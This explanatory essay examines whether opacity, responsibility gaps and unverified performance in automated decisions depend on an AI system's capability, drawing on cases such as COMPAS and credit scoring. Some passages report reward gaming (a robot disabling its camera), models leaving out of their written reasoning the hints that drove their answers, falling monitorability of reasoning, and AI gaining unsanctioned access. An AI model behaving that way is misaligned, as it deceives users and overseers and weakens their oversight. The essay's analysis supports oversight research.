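# Do AI safety problems in autonomous decision-making depend on how capable the system is?

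## What is being claimed, and the argument for it

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the literature concerns very capable machines, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. Other work starts with the machines, many of them simple, that already make decisions for people without anyone checking the result. On this view, three problems can arise when an organisation hands a decision to a machine: nobody can explain the decision, nobody is clearly responsible for it, and nobody has shown that the machine works. These problems are held to come from delegating the decision, however capable the machine is, so safety work is needed from the first time an organisation delegates one.

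Suppose a small lender uses a short scoring rule to decide loan applications. The software adds points for income and years in the present job, subtracts points for missed payments and certain postcodes, and compares the total with a cut-off. An applicant below the cut-off gets a refusal by email within a second, and no employee reads the file. The programmer who wrote the rule worked from a spreadsheet of old loans and left the company three years ago. Call-centre staff see only the word "declined", and nobody has ever compared the scores with what borrowers went on to repay. The rule is simple enough to work out with a pencil and hardly counts as artificial intelligence. Yet an applicant who rings up gets no reason for the refusal, finds nobody who will take responsibility for it, and has no grounds for believing it was right.

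Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a more elaborate lending example. A bank uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications, and its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling even though the algorithm isn't given applicants' race. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it relies on addresses in poor districts. They conclude that an algorithm which takes over work with a social side "inherits the social requirements" on that work, such as being open to inspection and having someone responsible for it.

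### Capability, autonomy and authority

The argument needs to separate capability, autonomy and authority, which people run together when they call machines "intelligent". Capability is how well a system performs tasks, and how wide a range of them, when tested. Autonomy is how far its outputs take effect without a person reviewing them first. Authority is what its owner permits it, and connects it, to do, such as refund money, deny a benefit or change files. A delegated decision is one that takes effect on a machine's output alone, or with only nominal human review, as when a clerk confirms four hundred refusals in a morning. The lender's rule has very little capability, complete autonomy, and authority over one decision that matters a good deal to the applicant.

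A robotic lawnmower is another machine with modest capability and a lot of autonomy. It cuts grass all afternoon while its owner is out, though only inside the boundary wire. A chess engine on a laptop plays better than any human but has no autonomy, since it only displays a move that the player may ignore. If the same engine sends its moves straight to an online account, it becomes fully autonomous but plays no better. When Deep Blue, the IBM machine, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a person moved the pieces for it. The decisions were still delegated to the machine, because that person's job was to carry out the moves, not to judge them.

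A system's autonomy, authority and capability can change separately. Suppose that in January a shop's chatbot proposes refunds of up to $50 and an employee approves each one. In February the shop stops reviewing these refunds, which changes the chatbot's autonomy. In March it raises the limit to $5,000, which changes the chatbot's authority. The chatbot's capability changes only in April, when the shop switches to a better language model and leaves everything else the same. A system can have enormous authority even when it has very few options. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) mentions an agent that can either press or not press a button that cuts the power to a million houses. By one mathematical measure of an agent's influence, this choice amounts to a single bit.

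Researchers who study AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text) have made much the same distinctions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as something developers choose. They describe five versions of an agent with the same model, tools and request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. The versions differ only in whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They also describe an agent that can use only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. That agent has high autonomy but very little of what they call agency, which is close to authority. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related distinction by splitting "intelligence" into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger,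 2025), to argue that people and organisations will mostly keep control of advanced AI.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned the distinction into company procedure at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, and then decide what the company will allow it to do, from A1 to A5. The scheme is based on the human workplace, where an able employee may still need a signature. The two scales are linked, though, because the capability rating caps the allowed level. A pattern-recognition model at C1 therefore stays at A1, where a person calls on it for each task. Elsewhere they accept that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, which is roughly the lawnmower's situation. Under the cap, the lender's rule could not run unattended. But the cap is a policy for careful firms, and nothing in the technology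 enforces it on anyone else.

Other scales mix autonomy with capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade autonomy partly by how many tasks a system can carry out: a single automated task counts as "restricted" autonomy, a range of them as "partial". A rule that decides one kind of loan would count as restricted even if no person reviewed its decisions. This matters in practice because they also suggest that agents that only execute predefined workflows, as the lender's rule does, may need little oversight. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability tests. Anyone who measures autonomy that way will find that it rises with capability, and will tend to overlook a simple system that acts unsupervised.

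### The weak claim, the strong claim and the threshold view

The first of the three problems is opacity, which means that a person with a reason to know cannot find out why a decision came out as it did. The second is a responsibility gap, which occurs when it seems that someone should answer for a harm but no one meets the usual conditions for blame. Those conditions are roughly that the person knew, or should have known, what was happening and could have prevented it. The third is a lack of verification, which means that there is no evidence, from before or during use, that a system performs as required under the conditions of use.

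The weak claim is that all three problems can occur at every level of capability once an organisation delegates decisions. The strong claim is that they are equally frequent, harmful and hard to solve at every level. Both conflict with the threshold view, which is that the safety problems that matter begin only above some level of capability.

One convincing example at each level of capability would establish the weak claim. The strong claim is much harder to support, because a single measured difference between weak and strong systems would refute it. The lender's rule counts against the threshold view only if wrongly refusing a loan is a safety problem that matters. Someone who holds that view can accept every fact about the applicant and reply that the case is minor compared with a machine that escapes human control. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what should count as a safety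 problem, which no example can settle.

Hardly anyone explicitly defends the strong claim, but some well-known statements come close to it. Popular Science's 2015 article *The Looming Threat of Artificial Unintelligence* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks the near-term risks of AI have to do with autonomy and nothing to do with intelligence. Calo imagined an algorithm that denies people credit because they use a mostly African-American social network, even though nobody meant to discriminate. In the same article, the roboticist Alan Winfield worried about "rather dumb, unintelligent bits of AI having potentially major consequences". Both men were talking about where harm would come from soon, and neither said that a more capable system would cause just as much of it. The weak claim is enough to cover everything they described.

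Amodei and colleagues are more careful. They name three trends in AI research: reinforcement learning (training by reward), growing complexity of agents and environments, and growing autonomy. They write that safety problems "can exist without any of these three trends", but that each trend could amplify them. A system that only gives recommendations has limited power to hurt anyone, while one that runs an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct. In effect, they make the weak claim and deny the strong one. Their support is indirect, however, because they list different problems. They discuss accidents, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer, or one that switches off its own camera so that it finds no mess. They do link capability to accidents like the second, since an agent "may need to be quite sophisticated"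 to game its reward in a dangerous way. The closest overlap is distributional shift, where a system fails silently on inputs unlike those it trained on, which is largely a verification problem.

There are also serious arguments for the threshold view. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, quote an earlier work that puts the failures of narrow AI on the same level as those in ordinary cybersecurity and calls the case of AGI "fundamentally different". Bostrom and Yudkowsky offer a possible reason for the difference. Engineers can list what could go wrong inside a reactor and make each failure harmless, but nobody can write such a list for a system that acts across thousands of situations, some of which no human has met. Its builders would have to check what the system is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are concerned about misalignment, in which a system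 pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended.

Yet the same chapter opens with the mortgage case and treats it as a real ethical problem. This is consistent with the weak claim, because a new class of problem can begin at some level of capability while older problems continue below it. The two would conflict only if the weak claim also held that problems below that level don't matter.

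### The argument by premises

Set out in steps, the argument for the weak claim runs like this.

1. A person who takes a decision can ordinarily give reasons for it, answer for the result, and notice when something has gone wrong.
2. Delegating the decision removes that person from the point where it takes effect.
3. Nothing about low capability puts the reasons, the answerability or the noticing back.
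4. High capability does not guarantee their return either.
5. So opacity, responsibility gaps and missing verification can arise at any level of capability.

The opening premise overstates how well people make decisions, since plenty of loan officers refuse an applicant on a hunch and find a respectable reason afterwards. But the argument needs only a weaker claim, that there was somebody whom the applicant could question and the bank could discipline, and who might have paused over an odd-looking file.

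The dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American proposal of 1983 to destroy Soviet missiles from orbit, showed how important that last function can be. Satellites would have had to detect a launch and lasers to fire within seconds, which left no time for a person to take part. Computer scientists objected that the most likely result was a false alarm that started a war. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but a person could still call off the response. The computer scientists thought the machines were not capable enough for the job, so their objection did not depend on machines becoming too capable.

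Delegation removes a person from one point in the process, but not from the organisation. The lender still has directors, and it could publish its rule, name an officer who answers for refusals, run an appeals desk or test the scores every quarter. Any of these would replace some of what the loan officer did. Because the effect of delegation depends on what the organisation does next, the argument supports the "can" in the conclusion, but it would not support "does", let alone "equally often".

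The best objection to the third premise is that simple systems are easy to read and test, so low capability does restore some protection. This is often true. Anyone with the lender's ten or so lines of code could explain every refusal. But a system with low capability isn't always simple, since a large neural network can perform badly and also be unreadable. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a case from industrial control in the 1970s and 1980s. Engineers had long used plain controllers, such as thermostats, without surprises. Then they introduced adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings. Some of these ran steadily for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled again. During the steady period, the incoming signal carried too little information for the controller to estimate the quantities it worked with, so its estimates drifted. The oscillation supplied the missing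 information, and the controller recovered. Designers had no way to predict this, because it happened only when the controller was running the real plant. No one would call such a device intelligent, yet testing it beforehand did not reveal how it would fail. The example also shows that the added complexity introduced the problem, so it supports the weak claim but counts against the strong one.

Very capable systems might restore what delegation took away, by writing out explanations or flagging their own uncertainty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its programming agent Claude Code, offers some evidence for the flagging. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic adds that the agent may be stopping at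 the wrong moments or asking needless questions. So capability can restore some of the noticing, but it is unclear how much. It does less for answerability. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that punishing a machine would be meaningless, so the blame has to fall on a person or a company, and better performance does not settle which.

### Three thought experiments

Each of the following lenders delegates its decisions completely, and they sit at very different levels of capability.

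The first bank tosses a coin, lends on heads, refuses on tails, and says so openly. The coin has no capability as a judge of borrowers. The decision is not opaque, since a refused applicant knows that the coin came up tails. The applicant has been given no justification, but that is a separate complaint. There is no responsibility gap either, because whoever adopted the coin knew what it would do and could have adopted something else. Nobody has verified that the coin works, and nobody could, because any short trial would show that it cannot tell good borrowers from bad. The second premise should therefore not be read too broadly. The coin removes the loan officer, but somebody else becomes answerable at once because the method is so plainly bad.

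Another bank decides applications using a ten-line rule whose text it keeps secret. The rule is opaque to the applicant, but the bank could end that by disclosing a single page. The bank knows what its rule does, so it meets the usual conditions for blame, though an applicant without the text may never be able to prove a fault. Verification may also be missing, since the example doesn't specify whether the bank has tested the rule, and outsiders would have to take the bank's word that it had.

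Now suppose a flawless system that lends to every applicant who would repay and to no others. Nobody, including its makers, understands how it does this, so it is completely opaque. There is still no responsibility gap, because the system makes no mistakes for anyone to answer for. A refused applicant may feel entitled to a reason, but that complaint is about opacity.

Even if a system is flawless, showing that it is can be difficult. The bank can watch its accepted borrowers repay, but it never learns what the refused ones would have done unless it lends to a sample of them anyway. It is possible to have evidence that a system works without understanding how it does so. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its individual moves, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky say they were justified in being confident that its moves would tend towards a win. However, lending decisions lack the clear result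 that follows every chess game.

| Who or what decides | Opacity | Responsibility gap | Missing verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin | No | No | Yes; a trial would show that it fails |
| A secret ten-line rule | Yes, for the applicant | No | Only if the bank has not tested it |
| A flawless system nobody understands | Yes, for everyone | No, as it makes no errors | Yes, until someone tests its refusals |

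None of the three cases has all the problems, so delegation alone does not produce all of them. Opacity and missing verification each occur near the bottom of the capability scale and at the top, as the weak claim requires. Every entry in the column for responsibility gaps is "no", because a gap requires both a wrongful harm and knowledge so scattered that nobody had enough of it, and these cases are too simple to combine the two.

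The lender from the beginning comes closer to a responsibility gap, because its programmer had left, its call centre staff were uninformed and its directors assumed that the rule was fine. Calo feared outcomes of this sort, with "a lot of victims without perpetrators". A sceptic will answer that the directors were negligent because they should have checked, so somebody is to blame. The weak claim therefore still needs an argument in the case of the responsibility gap, and thought experiments about coins and rules do not provide one.

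### Two objections

One objection is that the argument proves too much. A benefits office without computers can send out refusals in stock phrases, split each decision among six employees and follow untested rules. An ordinary payroll program can underpay staff for years. If delegating decisions to any person or system can cause the three problems, they seem to have no special connection with AI.

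Most of this is true, and a defender of the weak claim can accept it. A paper bureaucracy has no machine capability at all, so if the problems do not depend on capability, we would expect to find them there too. Bostrom and Yudkowsky likewise describe responsibility, transparency and predictability as criteria for humans in social roles that also apply to the algorithms that replace them. The objection does weaken the tempting inference from the weak claim to a need for special rules about AI. Societies already have written reasons, appeals, audits and product testing, and perhaps these only need extending.

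Even simple software adds problems of its own. A clerk working from a bad manual may balk at an absurd case, but software applies the same mistake to every file overnight. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also write that bureaucrats already shelter behind procedures that spread blame, and that an expert system could be "an even better refuge". If officials can override the system, they take the blame personally when an override turns out wrong, but they can point to the machine if they leave its decision alone. That incentive gradually leads them to delegate decisions to the software, even when the process formally includes human review and the software has not improved.

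The other objection is harder to absorb. Even if capability does not cause the three problems directly, it matters indirectly, because people give better systems more decisions and bigger ones. A simple accounting identity makes the point precise:

harm = decisions × error rate × harm per error × share not caught

The figures below are illustrative and describe no real system.

| | Weaker system | Better system |
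|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong decisions | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Harm per error | $500 | $2,000 |
| Share not caught | 40% | 40% |
| Total harm | $10m | $40m |
| Harm per decision | $10 | $4 |

The better system makes a tenth as many mistakes per decision but does four times the damage. In this example, the extra volume exactly cancels the gain in accuracy, so both systems make 50,000 wrong decisions, and the whole increase in harm comes from the higher stakes of each one. To bring the total back to $10m at the new volume and stakes, the error rate would have to fall to 0.125%, or one decision in 800, which is a fortieth of the weaker system's rate. The better system could still be worth using, because somebody would otherwise have had to make the other nine million decisions. If clerks would have made them less accurately, the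 alternative could have done more than $40m of harm.

This refutes the strong claim that harm is equal at every level of capability. That would require the product of four separate factors to stay constant while capability changed at least one of them, which would be a coincidence. The weak claim still holds, since some harm remains wherever none of the factors is zero. The objector is still right on an important point, that anyone forecasting total harm has to ask how much people will hand over to these systems, and people hand over more to systems that do well.

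Anthropic's figures suggest that how much autonomy people give an AI system is only loosely related to its capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas an effect of capability alone should have produced jumps. Users' familiarity with the agent seems to have played a part. New users let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, as one would expect if people gave the agent more freedom when its results improved.

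The share of errors not caught could rise or fall. Experienced users approved fewer actions in advance but interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. The data come from one company's product, whose users mostly write software, and the longest stretches became somewhat shorter again after mid-January. Applying the numbers to decisions about loans or benefits would be rash.

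How much harm an error can do depends on how much authority the system has. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of large language models, emphasizes this in his 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. In the near term, he was less worried about superintelligence than about "mediocre AI", unreliable software with a huge number of users and growing access to the outside world. He writes that in many ways "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often comes down to access. For example, a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Some of his other examples, such as fluent text for fraud, do need a fairly capable system, so he is better read as ranking access above intelligence than as dismissing intelligence.

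Williams and Yampolskiy made a similar point in 2021 when they wrote that current AI could do harm only through the power that people put directly in its control. This is true of the lender's rule, the coin and the lawnmower, because their owners decide exactly what each can affect. But if a system could obtain access that nobody gave it, greater capability would increase the harm it could do without any decision by its owner.

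## Decisions that nobody can explain

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* describes three reasons why someone, such as a borrower refused a loan, may be unable to find out how a decision was made. A company or government may keep the method secret. The method may be open to inspection, but the person can't read code or statistics. Or even an expert with all the code may be unable to follow the method, because a machine learned it from data and it has too many parts, or its parts don't match any idea that people use.

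Only this last kind, opacity of the mechanism, is directly linked to capability. A bank can keep ten lines of code secret as easily as a giant neural network, and a borrower who has never programmed can read neither. But an expert's ability to follow the mechanism depends on what happens inside the system, and developers have mostly produced more capable systems by making them larger and letting them learn more from data, which makes them harder to follow. Secrecy may also increase with capability, since owners have more reason to guard a valuable model, but that is a commercial choice. Some companies publish the full contents of their largest models, and the mechanism remains just as hard to follow.

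### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge's presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes it as a 1990s product that uses the answers to 137 questions to produce scores from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

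Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe, the developer, treated COMPAS as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the answers. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history in the report and could argue that the scores were wrong. Checking the answers would reveal a clerical mistake, such as an arrest that belonged to somebody else, but not whether his twelve earlier arrests had made up half the score or hardly any of it. He would need to know that to argue that they counted for too much. The judge knew no more than Loomis did about how the scores were produced. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

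The court did require reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges that the weights are secret, that nobody has validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, that some studies suggest it overrates the risk posed by minority offenders, and that it needs regular recalibration. Judges may not treat the score as the deciding factor. The trial judge had said he would have passed the same sentence without the score, so he had not delegated the decision. The case shows that even a simple product can be opaque when a judge is in charge. If a prison service used the same score to refuse parole automatically, the prisoner would know as little as Loomis did about how it was calculated, and would have no judge to hear his objections.

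COMPAS's mechanism is secret, but predicting crime about as well apparently doesn't require a complicated one. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple linear formula using only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS. The formula was right 67% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). The same article reports that a team led by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, matched COMPAS with a few rules about age, sex and prior convictions that would fit on a business card.

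So whatever complexity COMPAS had seems to have added very little accuracy. But a simple formula that predicts as well as COMPAS does not explain COMPAS's scores, because two methods can be about equally accurate and still disagree about many people. If one method were right for 65% of defendants and another for 67%, and they never made mistakes about the same person, they would disagree about 68% of defendants. The real overlap in mistakes is surely much larger, but Loomis still could not use the formula to learn why COMPAS gave him his scores, which only Northpointe could explain.

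Dressel and Farid also found that people recruited online, with little or no expertise in criminal justice, predicted reoffending about as well as the software. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) put accuracy at 62% for the volunteers and 65% for COMPAS. When they repeated the experiment, they got nearly the same result on the original data, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets, so Dressel and Farid's result does not count against prediction software in general.

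### Asthma and pneumonia

COMPAS is a weak system whose workings are secret. In a system whose workings nobody can read, a dangerous mistake may go unnoticed, as a medical case shows. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes how researchers in the 1990s used hospital records to train several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another method, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

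The pattern was real, though any doctor would expect the opposite. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the model would have sent these people home without the care that had kept their death rate low. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

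Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a model that gives each input its own curve, adds the curves together and allows some pairs of inputs to interact. The model predicted about as well as the more complicated methods they compared it with. It too had learned the asthma pattern, and a similar one for chronic lung disease, but this time people could see both. A doctor can look at the asthma curve, see that it slopes the wrong way and correct it.

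Each of these models could only estimate one risk from a patient's record, so very little capability was enough to create the danger. A better average score would not have removed the danger, because the test records came from the same hospitals as the training records and contained the same misleading pattern.

### Reading one small network

People can sometimes work out what is going on inside a neural network, and the effort this takes gives some idea of how opacity relates to size. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that could only do addition on a kind of clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 plus 71 is 13, because the total of 126 goes past 113 by 13. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nobody gave the network this rule. It had only examples to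 learn from, 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The dimensions in the 2023 paper imply that the network had roughly 226,000 weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The network turned out to be doing trigonometry. It converts each input into a position on a circle, using the sine and cosine of *wa* and *wb*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets the frequency. It then combines them using a formula from school mathematics:

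cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For every possible answer *c*, the network calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. At a single frequency, some wrong answers come very close. With *k* = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores about 0.998, but with *k* = 35 the same answer scores about −0.99. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies, and only the correct answer scores well on all of them.

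To support this account, Nanda and colleagues looked for repeating patterns in the weights, fitted formulas to individual neurons and removed parts of the calculation to see the effect. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse. Keeping only those frequencies reduced its error by 70%. The account is not quite complete, because the formulas fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well and the other 79 less well.

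Five researchers worked on the paper, and they write that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort", even though a child could do the network's task with a pencil. So a network can have almost no capability and still be opaque to its makers until somebody studies it at length. Watching its behaviour was also not enough to show what it was learning. The network memorised its examples early on and then did badly on new sums for thousands of rounds of training, while the trigonometric method was already forming inside it. Its test results suddenly improved only after about 10,000 of the 40,000 rounds.

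The explanation for one network may not apply to another. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes later work in which networks trained on the same kind of sum used one of two methods, which researchers named "Clock" and "Pizza". Large language models can have a million times as many weights as Nanda's network, and they do far more than one task. Nanda and colleagues said that researchers would need to automate the analysis for it to work at that scale. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, the fullest demonstrations that researchers can follow a mechanism as it forms still come from small networks of this kind. The strong claim therefore looks wrong about opacity of the mechanism, which is much harder to remove from a large system than from a small one.

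### What a refused customer is owed

A complete account of the sines and cosines would be useless to most people affected by a decision. Someone who asks "Why?" may want the mechanism, a reason they can contest, or a justification. For the small lender with the points rule, the mechanism is the whole calculation, which gave an applicant 52 points when she needed 55. A reason she can contest is that she lost five points for a missed payment in March, which she may be able to show was somebody else's. A justification would be evidence that people with missed payments default more often, and an argument that it is fair to refuse them for it. The lender could supply any one of these without the others.

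In the Loomis case, Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that a judge who considers a risk score must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. Under her approach, the judge would have to justify the sentence, but nobody would have to disclose how COMPAS calculates the score.

European law gives people a right to reasons they can contest. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment had rated her unable to afford it. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that made her credit look very good. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna listed what the company should have disclosed so that she could check the information,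 including the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and other scores from the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must explain to a customer, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The company cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

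It also dealt with secrecy more firmly than the court in Wisconsin did. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judgment ruled out an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The court based the right to an explanation on the customer's right to give her side and challenge the decision. That basis supports a right to a reason she can dispute more than a right to a justification. Suppose a company tells a customer that she would have got the contract if she had lived three streets away. This gives her something to dispute, but she still doesn't know whether her address predicts anything, or whether it should count even if it does.

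The right to an explanation applies to significant decisions that a company makes solely by automated means, regardless of how capable the system is. A company owes the same explanation whether it uses ten lines of code or a large neural network. It can find out how a change in the data would alter the result by changing one fact and running the system again, even if it doesn't understand the network. But if the system has many inputs, the company has to choose which changes to report. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a customer give more than a million combinations, and a company might prefer to mention a missed payment over a postcode.

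### When the system writes out its reasoning

Capable language models seem to offer a way round this difficulty, because they can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before giving an answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this text, called a chain of thought, as in a sense "pre-interpreted", since nobody has to translate it from the numbers inside the model. Neither COMPAS nor Nanda's network produced anything like it. If the text reflects what determines the answer, capability has made one kind of opacity easier to deal with.

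A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) breaks faithfulness down into requirements that researchers can test. The reasoning should be sufficient, so that knowing it makes the answer easier to predict. It should be complete, including everything in the question that influenced the answer. It should also be necessary, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer. If a model gets its answer directly from the question and then writes a plausible explanation, the explanation may match the answer perfectly but fail the test of necessity.

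A common experiment tests whether a model's written explanation is complete. Researchers give the model a multiple-choice question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model picks that answer but its explanation never mentions the hint, the explanation has left out something that mattered. In a loan decision, the equivalent of the hint might be a note in the file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal.

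Studies differ widely on how often reasoning models disclose that they used a hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason mentioned their use of hints less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 reasoning models with published weights and 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint. The hint went unmentioned in both the reasoning and the final answer in only 11.8% of these cases. The two studies used different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. *Lie to Me* (2026) also found wide differences between model families. For a refused borrower, the more worrying result in the larger study is that the final answer alone left out the hint more than half the time, since a company might show her only the answer.

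It is not clear that more capable models give more faithful accounts of their reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* notes that models trained to reason do better than models without that training, though still far from perfectly. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier experiments that cast particular doubt on larger models. It also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If so, how hard the task is for the model may matter more than capability alone. A routine loan application is presumably easy for the best models, so they may not need the written steps, and the text would then be a poor guide to the decision. This is an inference from tests on other kinds of question, and somebody would have to check it on loans.

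The newest evidence from a leading company is discouraging. When GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model had lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. The model's technical documentation, quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI added that its findings came largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers had signed a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

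Astra is more capable than Sol, but one comparison cannot show that capability caused the decrease. Design may matter as well. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their work without writing anything down. The experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of the reasoning, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. If companies do take it that far, they will have made their models more opaque through a design choice they could have avoided.

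A company that relies on unfaithful reasoning to explain its decisions also has a legal problem. The European court required an account of the procedure "actually applied", and an explanation that leaves out the branch manager's note does not provide one, however reasonable it sounds to the customer.

### Readable models or tested ones

Cynthia Rudin thinks that organisations should not use opaque models for important decisions. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, she argued that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original model, it could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. She found that simple models usually do about as well as opaque ones on tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of convictions. Examples include her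 rules for predicting crime and Caruana's pneumonia model. Readable models also make it easier to spot bad data, because a person can see which entries affected the result.

The philosopher Alex John London replied to this sort of argument, also in 2019, by comparing AI with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still unclear. They were right to use both because experience and trials had shown that the drugs helped. If an opaque system finds more tumours than one that doctors can understand, a hospital that insists on the understandable one may let patients die.

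London is right that people can justify using a system without understanding its mechanism, but his comparison depends on having the right kind of test. In a drug trial, researchers give the treatment to some patients and not to others, and compare what happens. The pneumonia network had only been shown to predict deaths in old records, and by that standard its predictions for patients with asthma looked correct. A trial like those used for drugs would probably have revealed the mistake, though some patients might have been harmed in the process.

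People also want different things from different decisions. A patient with a headache mostly wants the aspirin to work. Loomis and CK wanted to dispute decisions about them, and a trial of the system can't show whether it got one person's case wrong. On criminal sentences and credit, Rudin has the better argument, particularly because a readable model seems to lose so little accuracy there.

Her solution depends on a readable model being available. A lender that scores applicants on income and missed payments can already build one. If it wants a system that reads bank statements, answers letters and negotiates repayments, it will need something like a large language model, and nobody knows how to build a readable version of that.

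## Decisions that nobody answers for

A refused borrower can dispute the explanation she is given, but she still needs someone to dispute it with. A loan officer who turns down a good applicant usually meets both conditions for blame, knowledge and control, because she read the file and could have approved the loan.

Once a scoring rule makes the decision, the people who remain only partly meet the conditions. The lender's directors could have rejected the rule or lowered the cut-off, but they never chose to refuse this applicant and have never heard of her. At best they know that the rule makes mistakes at some rate. If they are to blame only when they could have foreseen this particular refusal, they escape blame by delegating. If it is enough that they could have foreseen refusals of this kind, which is roughly how negligence law works, delegation only moves the blame further up the organisation.

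### Machines that learn in use

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument runs like this.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, and control requires knowing how it will behave.
2. The manual for an ordinary machine gives its operator that knowledge, so she takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible again.
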